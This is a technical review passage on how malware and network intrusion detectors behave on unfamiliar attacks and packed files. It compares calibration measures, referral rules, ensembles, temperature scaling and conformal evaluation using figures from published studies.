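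Suppose that 1,000 malicious and 20,000 harmless traces arrive, roughly the proportion in the endpoint test set. Without referral, a detector with a TPR of 17% misses 830 malicious traces. At the stricter setting, the organisation refers 677 malicious and 9,280 harmless traces for analysis, and the detector misses about 240 of the 323 malicious traces it accepts. If the analysis is right about every referred trace, silent failures fall from 830 to about 240, but the organisation has to examine 47% of all traces. Referring the same number of traces at random would have left about 440 misses, so the score accounts for only about a third of the improvement, and the volume of referrals accounts for the rest.

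## Testing network intrusion detectors on unfamiliar attacks

A network-based detector may still catch malware that has passed every check on the endpoint, because packing does not hide a program's connections. But a learned network detector is trained on known attacks, so a new attack poses the same problem for it as a new packer does for a static detector. Research on network detectors also measures how confident the wrong verdicts were, which the packing experiments mostly do not.

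### What a network detector sees

Some network detectors read the contents of every packet. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is too slow for many fast networks, raises privacy concerns and is hindered by encryption. The alternative is to use flow records. A flow is the series of packets that two computers exchange, in both directions, using the same addresses, ports and protocol, until the connection ends or a time limit passes. Its record includes the duration, the number of packets and bytes, the times between packets and a few header fields, but not the packets' contents.

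Different attacks leave different marks in these records. According to *BGA* (2026), infected machines contact their controllers at regular intervals, denial-of-service attacks produce sudden floods of packets, and data thieves often send small amounts over long connections to stay below volume limits. A single record may not be enough to detect these patterns. If an infected computer exchanges two kilobytes with its controller once a minute, each of the day's 1,440 flows could be an ordinary web request, and only their regularity is suspicious. Developers therefore add features that cover several flows, such as the number of recent connections to the same destination.

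Most web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, and so does much malware. The security vendor WatchGuard reports that 96% of the malware it blocked arrived over TLS. Newer versions hide more of the opening exchange, or handshake, in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt the connection. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Handshakes Go Dark*, list what an observer on the network can still see:

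| | Plain HTTP | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3 with ECH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | visible | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Server's certificate | none sent | visible | hidden | hidden |
| Server's name | visible | visible | visible | hidden |
| IP addresses, packet sizes, directions and timing | visible | visible | visible | visible |

Rescorla, Oku and colleagues define the Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) extension in *RFC 9849*. They warn that the destination may still be apparent from the server's IP address or from unencrypted DNS queries, which look up a name's address.

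A detector that uses only sizes, counts and timings therefore loses much less to encryption than a static detector loses to packing. These features can still change for harmless reasons. *UniAlign* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that Android 7 typically uses TLS 1.2, while Android 10 uses TLS 1.3, which needs fewer rounds of messages to open a connection. A company that replaces its phones will see different flows even without an attack.

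### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the formula

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|,

where n is the number of verdicts, nₘ is the number in bin m, acc(m) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(m) is their average confidence. Take 1,000 verdicts from a two-class detector, sorted into three bins:

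| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.83 to 1.00 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.126 |

The ECE is 0.136, and nearly all of it comes from the most confident verdicts, which an organisation is least likely to review. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.18. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also describes this measure, for uses where confidence has to be reliable.

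A low ECE does not mean that a detector is useful. Pavlovic notes that a model can get a perfect ECE of 0 by always predicting the most common class and using that class's share as its confidence. The detector in the earlier wrapper example does this. The formula also does not include the direction of each gap, so overconfidence and excessive caution can produce the same ECE.

### Confidence with and without shift

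Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, measured the ECE of logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on two public benchmarks, each with separate training and test files. NSL-KDD has 125,973 training and 22,544 test records in five classes, and its test file includes 17 attack types that the training file lacks. UNSW-NB15 has 175,341 training and 82,332 test records in ten classes, and both files contain the same attack categories.

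Alalawi trained each classifier on 60% of the training file, then tested it on another part of that file, where the records came from the same distribution, and on the official test file.

| Benchmark | Classifier | ECE, same distribution | ECE, official test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 |
| NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.006 | 0.170 |
| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 |
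| UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 |

All three classifiers were well calibrated on familiar data from both benchmarks, so an ordinary test would not have revealed a problem. They were far too confident on NSL-KDD's official test file. XGBoost recognised 97% of the normal records in that file, but only 83% of the denial-of-service records and 64% of the probes, which scan a network for weaknesses. It recognised only 8% of the remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine. Alalawi concludes that the classifier confidently labelled many unfamiliar attacks as normal.

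A low calibration error for a single class can be misleading when the class is rare. XGBoost recognised 10% of user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine, yet its calibration error for that class was 0.002. The class makes up 67 of the 22,544 test records, so a classifier that gave every record a zero probability of belonging to it would have an error of only 0.003.

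Alalawi's cost estimates can be used to work out roughly how many attacks XGBoost missed without warning. If a missed attack costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the operator should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack is at least 1/21, or 4.8%. With XGBoost's original scores, this rule cost the equivalent of 3.09 false alarms per record. Raising an alarm on every record would have cost only 0.43, because 43% of the records are normal. False alarms can therefore account for at most 0.43 of the 3.09, and the rest must come from missed attacks, which works out at 23 to 27% of all attacks. XGBoost gave each of these a probability of more than 95% of being normal, so even an operator who reviewed every verdict below 95% confidence would have accepted them.

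The same calculation gives 5 to 9% for the random forest. The two classifiers' ECEs differ much less (0.206 and 0.170), so a buyer should ask for the number of confident misses as well as the ECE.

New attack types cannot explain all the errors on NSL-KDD. *Jev-IDS* (2026) tests detectors on 2,000 records from the same test file. Of the 1,126 attacks in that sample, 300 (27%) are of types absent from training. XGBoost misclassified about 38% of the attacks. Even if it got every attack of a new type wrong, more than a quarter of its errors would still be on types it had trained on. Known attacks in the test file must therefore also differ from those in training, or the mix of them must have changed.

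### The size of a shift and the harm it does

Alalawi also measured each shift with a domain classifier, a model trained to tell old data from new. A random forest received 5,000 records from the training distribution and 5,000 from the official test file, and predicted which set each record came from. Its AUC would be 0.5 if the two sets were indistinguishable. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the distance in their error bound the same way.

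The AUC was 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15, so both shifts were clear. The ECE rose by 0.16 to 0.21 on NSL-KDD but by less than 0.06 on UNSW-NB15, which shows that a large shift can do little harm to calibration. Two benchmarks are too few to show that the size of a shift is uninformative, and the benchmark with the higher AUC did have the larger rise in ECE. Alalawi also cautions that the two AUCs are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks have different features.

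More generally, a domain classifier's score is an unreliable estimate of damage to the detector. The classifier picks up any difference between old and new data, whether or not it affects the detector. If a software update changed one header value in every flow, the AUC would be 1, but a detector that did not use that value would work as before. If instead 2% of the new flows belonged to a new attack that the domain classifier recognised perfectly, and the other 98% looked like the old data, the AUC would be only 0.51, even if the detector missed all of those attacks. An operator can treat a high score as a reason to label some recent traffic, but needs the labels to find out whether the detector still works.

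### Leaving out one attack family

Leave-one-attack-out testing works like the left-out packer test, but leaves out a family of attacks instead of a packer. Alalawi removed one of seven attack families from the UNSW-NB15 training data, trained XGBoost to separate attacks from harmless traffic, and tested it on the removed family, repeating this for each of the seven.

Leaving an attack family out of training made almost no difference for six of the seven. XGBoost still detected at least 98% of each, because those attacks resembled the other attacks more than harmless traffic. But for Fuzzers, which send random or malformed input to a program to make it fail, detection fell from 90% to 40%.

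To look for a cause of the failure, Alalawi measured how well a random forest could separate each family from harmless traffic and from the other attacks. Fuzzers were the hardest to separate from harmless traffic, with an AUC of 0.942, compared with at least 0.997 for every other family. Shellcode and Worms were slightly more distinct from the other attacks than Fuzzers were, yet XGBoost detected at least 99% of both, so being unlike other attacks did not explain the failure.

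This failure may have given more warning than the one on NSL-KDD. XGBoost gave Fuzzers attacks an average probability of 0.59 of being harmless, but that average includes the 40% it detected, which must all have scored 0.5 or below. The average for the attacks it missed could therefore be between 0.65 and 0.98. A referral rule would catch most of them if the average were near 0.65, but few if it were near 0.98.

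One failing family is weak evidence for a general rule, and Alalawi presents the link between failure and harmless-looking traffic only as an association. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) points to a different factor. Its leave-one-attack-out results on a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 benchmark agree with earlier work in which detectors caught most unseen attacks but failed on groups that differed markedly from the training attacks. Both explanations can be true, because a detector has no sound basis for judging an attack unlike its training data and will probably label it harmless if it also resembles harmless traffic. A tester should measure how similar each left-out family is to the training attacks and to harmless traffic.

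### Results on newer datasets

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) separates the effect of new attacks from the effect of time. It uses CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a benchmark of about 876,000 flows recorded over ten days, with different attacks on different days. Three types of model scored a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.79 to 0.82 on a random split. They did about as well when trained on the earliest 60% of each class and tested on the rest. Splitting the whole dataset at a single date left seven attack families out of the training data. Macro-F1 then fell to 0.02, and the ECE rose to between 0.73 and 0.83.

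This supports the view that new attacks do more harm than the passage of time, at least over ten days. But the fall to 0.02 exaggerates the danger. A classifier cannot output a label absent from its training data, so its recall on the seven missing families had to be zero. If it labelled some of those flows as a different attack, it would still have raised an alarm. Alalawi's leave-one-attack-out test avoids this problem because the model only has to decide between "attack" and "harmless".

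*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that its models detected none of the unseen attack families. Their F1 still stayed above 0.998 because one class made up nearly all of the test data.

A second experiment in *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* shows that a detector can fail even on a category of attack it was trained on. A random forest learned from the 2018 data to separate harmless traffic from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target from many machines. It then labelled almost all the traffic from two days of a 2019 benchmark as harmless, with an ECE of 0.93 on one day and 0.91 on the other. Both benchmarks contain DDoS attacks, but the attackers used different techniques, and 36 of the 45 shared features had shifted severely. The good result on UNSW-NB15 may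 therefore depend on how similar the attacks within each category were, not just on their shared category names.

### Repairing confidence with labelled traffic

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing the model itself. Alalawi first fitted the adjustment to held-out records from the training distribution, which did not help on the shifted NSL-KDD data. Temperature scaling left XGBoost's ECE at 0.208 and raised the random forest's from 0.170 to 0.205. Calibrating a detector on the vendor's own test data therefore does not make its confidence reliable on a customer's network.

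Calibrating on labelled records from the shifted data worked much better. Alalawi used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency of attacks observed at similar scores, while never mapping a higher score to a lower probability. With 100 labelled records, XGBoost's ECE fell from 0.206 to 0.047. With the full set of 5,636, it was 0.042, and recall on remote-to-local attacks rose from 8% to 55%. Recall could change because Alalawi adjusted each of the five classes separately, which can change which class scores highest.

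Collecting a similar set of 100 labeled records on a real network could require labeling far more than 100. Each sample contained 57 attacks and 43 normal records, matching the proportions in the test file. In a network where one flow in a thousand is malicious, an analyst would have to label about 57,000 random flows to find 57 attacks. Each sample also included only 4 to 8 of the 17 new attack types.

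Recalibration cannot prepare a detector for attacks that nobody has labelled yet, and it may not help even when labels are available. When Alalawi included Fuzzers in the recalibration sample of a detector that had not trained on them, their detection rate fell from 40% to 34%. In the DDoS experiment, recalibration on the first 10% of each day's traffic reduced the ECE to 0.11 on one day and 0.02 on the other. The correlation between verdicts and true labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose to only 0.26 on the first day but to 0.71 on the second. The model already ranked the second day's flows well and needed only a better threshold, but it ranked the first day's flows poorly, and recalibration could not improve that ranking. An operator who monitored only the ECE would have thought that detection had recovered on both days.

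If the operator only needs to decide when to raise an alarm, a new threshold may be enough. In the example where a miss is penalised 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, choosing XGBoost's threshold on the labelled sample cut the penalty from 3.09 to 0.13, and recalibration cut it to 0.14. For the random forest, the penalty was 0.12 with the new threshold and 0.35 with recalibration. If the ranking itself has failed, the detector needs retraining.

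### Old benchmarks, real traffic and disguised attacks

Both of Alalawi's benchmarks contain simulated traffic from a single testbed. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of a dataset from 1999, and *Jev-IDS* acknowledges that NSL-KDD does not reflect current traffic. Some of the dataset's features, such as the number of failed logins, come from the contents of a connection, which a detector cannot read if the traffic is encrypted. The size of the calibration errors on these benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to what a company should expect today.

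Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, found distribution shift on real networks, using data from a working security operations centre. But real traffic is hard to label, and detectors are easy to test badly on it. Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, studied 62 recordings of real incidents involving Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use. They trained detectors to find connections between infected machines and their controllers, and always tested them on recordings not used in training. The best F1 was 0.878, while flagging every flow would have scored 0.711.

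They then deliberately made a common mistake by counting how often each handshake fingerprint occurred in all the data instead of only the training data. This alone raised the F1 of a detector that used handshake features by 0.28. Many fingerprints belonged to a single attack campaign, so they helped the detector recognise that campaign but not the next one, much as a packer's marks do. The malicious share also depended on whether they counted flows or connections. Of the 17,577 flows, 55.1% were malicious, but many flows shared a source and destination, and only 4.2% of the distinct connections were malicious. In 20 of the 62 recordings, no encrypted flow went to a known controller, so every flow in them counted as harmless.

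An unseen attack type also differs from a known attack in disguise. Packing alone doesn't change the traffic that a network detector analyzes. If malware authors change how a program communicates, the attack's features change but its label stays the same. This is closer to the DDoS experiment than to leaving out a whole family. Wang and colleagues' method is meant for such shifts, since it assumes a fixed set of labels. It trains a model to represent traffic similarly across network conditions, and it improved average accuracy by only 2.51% over ordinary training.

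None of these studies compares the same malware with and without disguised traffic, so they do not measure how obfuscation affects a network detector's confidence. A direct test would record traffic from both versions of each program under the same network conditions and report how often the detector confidently misses each version.

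## Measuring uncertainty from the classifier's own probabilities

Most detectors already produce a probability, which can serve as an uncertainty score without an extra model. The operator sets a cut-off, accepts every verdict whose confidence reaches it and sends the other files for further analysis. With a cut-off of 0.9, these are the files whose probability of being malicious is between 0.1 and 0.9.

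This rule catches ambiguous files, such as the ransomware variant that a model scored as 45% malicious, but it misses confident errors. The packed file in the logistic example got a 0.047 probability of being malicious, so the rule accepts its "harmless" label. How well the rule works depends on how many of the detector's errors are on ambiguous files. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many uncertainty scores on image classifiers. Simple probability scores were the best at catching ordinary misclassifications, but other kinds of score did better on images unlike the training data.

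In *Redefining Trust*, Sayadi, He and colleagues applied the rule to detectors that classify programs by counts of events inside the processor. They trained the detectors on trojans, botnets, backdoors and viruses, then tested them on other types of malware, such as worms and rootkits. Referral raised a random forest's F1 from 0.955 to 1 on the test set where malware was easiest to tell from harmless programs, and from 0.853 to 0.91 on the hardest set.

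These gains assume that a human judges every referred case correctly, and the researchers do not report how many cases they referred. Referring every case would also have produced an F1 of 1. If the reviewers made no mistakes, every error that remained on the hardest set was one the detector made with enough confidence to avoid referral. The F1 of 0.91 on that set means that more than half of the original errors were of this kind.

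### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence that is too high or too low on average. Let zₖ be a network's output for class k before conversion to a probability. The developer divides every output by the same number T, the temperature:

pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled files kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. With two classes, the probability that a file is malicious depends only on z, the malicious-class output minus the benign-class output, and becomes p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).

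Suppose that T is 2. The packed file with z = −3 keeps its "harmless" label, but its confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.818, so a cut-off of 0.9 now refers it. However, the same cut-off also refers the unpacked malicious file with z = 3, which the detector labelled correctly, because confidence depends only on the size of z, not its sign. Dividing every z by 2 leaves the files in the same order of confidence, so a cut-off of 0.9 after scaling refers the same files as one of 0.988 before it. An organisation that can analyse 500 files a day would therefore refer the same 500 with or without temperature scaling.

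The order can change when there are more than two classes, or when a developer calibrates several models before combining them. Yumlembam and colleagues averaged the probabilities of a LightGBM model, calibrated with isotonic regression, and ten neural networks, calibrated with temperature scaling. On ordinary EMBER test files, calibration reduced accepted wrong verdicts from 147 to 96, while accepted correct verdicts fell only from 282,256 to 281,026. They chose a new cut-off after calibrating, so a change in the order may explain only part of this gain.

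### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Other methods obtain several probabilities for each file and check whether they agree. Ideally, a developer would average the predictions of every network that fits the training data, giving more weight to the more plausible networks. No one can compute that average for large networks, so these methods use a small sample of networks.

Monte Carlo dropout takes the sample from a single network:

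1. During training, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. This is ordinary dropout, a common way to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few units.
2. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Here they leave it on.
3. The detector processes the same file several times. Different units are off each time, so the probability varies.
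4. The average of these probabilities becomes the detector's output, and their spread measures uncertainty.

A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks instead. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), the members share an architecture and training data but start from different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training files. Each member scores the file being checked, and the detector averages the scores.

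Networks that fit the training data equally well can give different answers on unfamiliar files. Both methods therefore use disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of data.

### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

Entropy, used earlier for the bytes in a file, also measures how undecided a probability is. For a probability of malice p, it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which runs from 0 bits at complete certainty to 1 bit at p = 0.5. If M members give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, then

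H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ) + D.

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual members, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, D, is their disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Papers also call it "mutual information" or "knowledge uncertainty". *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) points out that total entropy can be high for two reasons: either the members disagree, or each is unsure. Three cases with four members show the difference:

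| Members' probabilities of malice | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 |

In the first case all four members are undecided, which suggests that the classes overlap and the file needs another kind of analysis. In the second case each member is confident but they disagree, which suggests a lack of training data that new labels could supply. Total entropy is the same in both cases, so both files would be referred for review.

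Suppose the file in the third case is malicious. All four members classify it as harmless with 98% confidence, so both scores are low and the organisation accepts the wrong verdict. This can easily happen with packed malware, because members trained on the same unpacked files can all treat hidden imports as absent, even if their random seeds differ.

With two classes, total entropy falls steadily as the average probability moves away from 0.5 in either direction, so it ranks files in the same order as the confidence of the averaged verdict. An ensemble may produce a better average than a single network does, but only the two terms on the right of the equation can rank files differently from that confidence.

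### A test of 24 Android detectors

In 2021, Li and colleagues published an early and unusually broad test of these methods on malware. They combined each of four neural networks for detecting Android malware with six approaches to calibration, making 24 detectors. DeepDrebin checks an application for particular features, MultimodalNN combines five kinds of features, DeepDroid reads sequences of instructions, and Droidetec reads sequences of calls to system functions.

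The six approaches were no calibration, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational Bayesian inference, a deep ensemble and a weighted deep ensemble. Variational inference learns a mean and a standard deviation for each network weight, then draws new weights from those distributions for each pass. The weighted ensemble gives some members more influence than others. The methods that needed several probabilities got them from ten passes or ten members.

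Li and colleagues first trained and tested the detectors on different parts of Drebin, a collection of 5,560 malicious and 42,333 harmless applications. All 24 were between 98.15% and 99.44% accurate, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.015. They then tested the same detectors on applications from another source, VirusShare, and accuracy fell to between 52.85% and 82.69%. The results for DeepDrebin show how much the methods differed:

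| Method | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, other source | ECE, same source | ECE, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 99.28% | 63.96% | 0.006 | 0.359 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.28% | 63.96% | 0.007 | 0.363 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.32% | 74.39% | 0.002 | 0.274 |
| Variational inference | 98.88% | 82.69% | 0.012 | 0.210 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.37% | 61.76% | 0.005 | 0.394 |
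| Weighted ensemble | 99.36% | 59.49% | 0.004 | 0.397 |

About 97% of the VirusShare applications were malicious, so the lower accuracy mostly reflects missed malware. The published figures imply that uncalibrated DeepDrebin's TPR fell from 96% to about 63%. Temperature scaling reduced its average cross-entropy loss on these files from 5.52 to 1.65 by making the probabilities behind wrong verdicts less extreme, but it corrected none of those verdicts.

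Variational inference was the least accurate method for DeepDrebin on familiar files but the most accurate on the new source, so a developer who chose by the ordinary test score would have rejected it. For MultimodalNN, however, it lowered accuracy on VirusShare from 69.02% to 58.17%, while a deep ensemble raised accuracy to 72.66%. For DeepDroid, Monte Carlo dropout did best, raising accuracy from 52.85% to 65.50%.

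The researchers also discarded verdicts whose entropy exceeded a cut-off and measured accuracy on the rest. This barely helped the uncalibrated networks, which gave many VirusShare files an entropy of zero. It worked much better for DeepDrebin with dropout or variational inference. Ensembles helped the other three networks somewhat, especially on files with an entropy below 0.3.

Temperature scaling seemed to do very well at strict cut-offs, with accuracy close to 100% for three of the networks. It cannot change how the files rank by entropy, but it probably raised their entropy, so the same cut-off accepted fewer of them. A fair comparison would use cut-offs that give every method the same coverage (the share of files whose verdicts the organisation accepts).

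Total entropy was also closely related to disagreement among the members in a sample of 2,000 VirusShare applications. Files on which all the members were equally undecided must therefore have been uncommon, so splitting the entropy would have changed few referrals. That may not hold for heavily encrypted programs, because malicious and harmless ones can look the same.

Li and colleagues trained the detectors on applications from 2014 and tested them on applications from each month of 2015 and 2016. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on malicious files and the accuracy on harmless files, fell substantially. MultimodalNN with variational inference did best, at about 80%. Verdicts with low entropy were still more reliable than others. However, all but two detectors gave most files low entropy even as their errors increased.

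MultimodalNN with variational inference also shows how referral can appear to work while malware gets through. Its accuracy on accepted files was high because about 90% of the applications in the collection were harmless and it classified most of those correctly. But it misclassified most of the malicious files it accepted until the entropy cut-off approached 0.9, when it accepted nearly every file.

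In the worst test on malware deliberately altered to mislead the model, all 12 detectors based on DeepDrebin or MultimodalNN misclassified all 1,100 files with almost complete confidence, so uncertainty gave no protection.

### A recent test on packed Windows files

The most direct recent evidence on packing comes from Yumlembam and colleagues, who trained their combination of LightGBM and ten networks on EMBER and tested it on the packed files that Aghakhani and colleagues had collected. The detector was about 72% accurate. It caught 99% of the malware but also flagged 84% of the harmless files, so 85,881 of its 87,881 errors were false alarms.

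They set the cut-offs on EMBER files, as a developer without labelled examples from the new packers would have to. On ordinary EMBER test files, the calibrated probability rule had accepted only 96 of 1,496 wrong verdicts, or 6%. On the packed files, it accepted 52%:

| Referral rule | Files referred | Correct verdicts accepted (of 223,833) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 87,881) | Missed malware accepted (of 2,000) |
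|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability | 32% | 165,329 | 45,702 | 23 |
| Disagreement | 50% | 124,060 | 31,550 | 159 |
| Average member entropy | 62% | 95,174 | 21,973 | 106 |
| Total entropy | 64% | 92,168 | 21,284 | 89 |

Total entropy let through fewer than half as many errors as the probability rule, but it referred twice as many files. If the operator had used the probability rule and referred extra files at random to match that total, about 24,600 errors would have remained. Most of the improvement therefore came from referring more files, and choosing them better avoided only about 3,300 errors.

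For missed malware, the simple probability rule was clearly better. Among the files that the detector labelled harmless, the probability rule accepted 7,722 correct verdicts and 23 wrong ones, while total entropy accepted 4,429 correct verdicts and 89 wrong ones. A likely reason is that the probability came from the whole detector, while the entropy came only from the ten networks. If LightGBM gives a file a 0.9 probability of malice and the networks all give it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.5 and the probability rule refers the file. The networks' entropy is low, so the entropy rule accepts it. A developer should calculate uncertainty from every model that contributes to the verdict.

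The 2,000 misses are too small a share of the errors to affect the totals much, so a buyer who looked only at the overall reduction in wrong verdicts would have chosen the rule that was worse at catching intrusions.

### Methods that need only one pass

A developer can also train a single network to estimate how much evidence its prediction is based on. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes evidential deep learning, which replaces the usual output probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible probabilities. For two classes, the network produces two positive numbers, α₁ and α₂, and the probability of the first class is α₁/(α₁ + α₂). The pairs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give 0.5, but the larger total in the second pair indicates far more evidence.

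It is difficult to get the network to produce small numbers for unfamiliar files. PriorNet, a method of this type, needs examples of unfamiliar files during training. Yumlembam and colleagues, who also tested PriorNet, used artificially altered examples, which may not resemble files from a new packer. When PriorNet replaced the ten networks, the total entropy rule accepted 45,017 of 91,345 wrong verdicts on the packed files, or 49%, compared with 24% for the ensemble. Part of that gap comes from a looser cut-off, since the rule referred fewer files with PriorNet (39%).

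*Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) used evidential learning without such examples to identify the stage of a network attack. The method recognised anomalous inputs in a simulation, but the researchers had not yet repeated the training with different random seeds or tested the method in realistic conditions.

Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model to predict whether each verdict is correct. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) takes this approach because it avoids retraining the first model. However, the second model has to learn from known mistakes, so it may not detect the mistakes that a new packer causes.

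Newer kinds of detector have the same problem with confidence. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) reports that language models given network traffic features as text can match the accuracy of XGBoost and LightGBM on standard benchmarks, but that their probabilities are often poorly calibrated and confident errors are common. *Deciding When Not to Decide* (2025) presents NeutroSENSE, an intrusion detector whose uncertainty score was higher on average for misclassified records than for correct ones. This is encouraging, but the average does not show how many errors had low scores. The paper also sets each class's cut-off at the 80th percentile of that class's test-set scores, which an operator could not do in advance.

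### Running costs

The methods differ most in how many models the developer trains and how many times the detector processes each file. The figures for repeated passes and ensembles use the ten that Li and colleagues chose:

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per file | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 1 | 1 | none |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | labelled files to choose T |
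| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 10 | dropout in the network |
| Variational inference | 1 | 10 | about twice as many learned values |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | storage for ten networks |
| PriorNet | 1 | 1 | examples of unfamiliar files |
| Evidential learning | 1 | 1 | a different training method |
| Second model | 1, plus the second model | 1 in each | labelled correct and wrong verdicts |

For a company with 100,000 files a day, ten passes per file means a million evaluations a day. The amount of computation depends on what the detector reads. A detector that uses EMBER features extracts each file's list of numbers once and can reuse it for every pass. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) warns that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need an extremely large amount of computation when a network reads the raw bytes of each program. It instead measures the instability of the conclusions reached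 by several language-model agents, but running those agents also takes computation.

Extra passes may still take little work compared with the analysis that follows. In the test on packed files, switching from the probability rule to total entropy would have raised the number of files to examine from about 100,700 to 198,300. A small difference in how well a score detects errors can therefore matter more than the computation it requires.

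An operator could save computation by running the ensemble only on files for which a single network has low confidence. But the ensemble would then never check the files that the network misclassifies with high confidence, which are the ones that most need checking.

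## Measuring uncertainty by comparison with known files

A detector's confidence measures how much better a file fits one label than the other, so a file with a 0.95 probability of being harmless may still fit both labels badly. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues consider it more promising to compare a new file directly with the training files of a class. If the new file differs from them much more than they differ from one another, the detector has little basis for its verdict, however high its confidence.

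### Conformal evaluation

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, built a warning system on this kind of comparison. Barbero and colleagues later worked out the theory behind it and made it much faster, in a version they call Transcendent. The method, conformal evaluation, has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a nonconformity measure, a function A that scores how different a file z is from a collection B of earlier files. The score is α = A(B, z), and a higher score means a stranger file. A simple choice is the distance between the file's features and the average features of the class.
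2. The developer computes this score for n calibration files, whose labels are known and match the class that the detector predicted.
3. The p-value of a new file with score α* is the share of calibration files that are at least as strange: p = (number of calibration files with αᵢ ≥ α*) / n.
4. If p is below the threshold for that class, the organisation refers the file. Otherwise it accepts the detector's verdict.

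Suppose the detector labels a new file harmless, and the developer has 20 harmless calibration files. The new file is 8.1 units from the class average. Nineteen of the calibration files are closer and one is further away, so the share further away is p = 1/20 = 0.05. This is below the harmless class's threshold of 0.10, so the organisation refers the file, even if the detector's confidence was 0.99.

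With 20 calibration files, p can change only in steps of 0.05. A threshold of 0.001 would need at least a thousand files per class to be meaningful.

The p-value for the predicted class is called the credibility of the verdict. The papers also use a second number, 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes, and call it confidence. It is not the model's probability, so "conformal confidence" is a clearer name. If ŷ is the predicted class,

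credibility = p(ŷ), and conformal confidence = 1 − max p(y) over all y other than ŷ.

Three files that a detector labels harmless show the difference:

| File | p-value, harmless | p-value, malicious | Credibility | Conformal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles harmless files only | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Resembles both classes | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Resembles neither | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

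The last row is the file from the example. Its conformal confidence is perfect because it resembles malicious files even less than harmless ones. Only its low credibility shows that it resembles neither class well.

### A guarantee that fails under shift

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen error rate ε, and it includes the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. Shafer and Vovk's *Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* explains that this guarantee holds for any probability distribution and any nonconformity measure, as long as the examples are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely.

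If the new file comes from the same source as the calibration files, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it ranks among the strangest 5% about 5% of the time. (The exact guarantee requires counting the new file too, which would make p in the example 2/21, or 0.095.) Files from a new packer come from a different source, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. They may nearly all rank among the strangest, or all rank in the middle.

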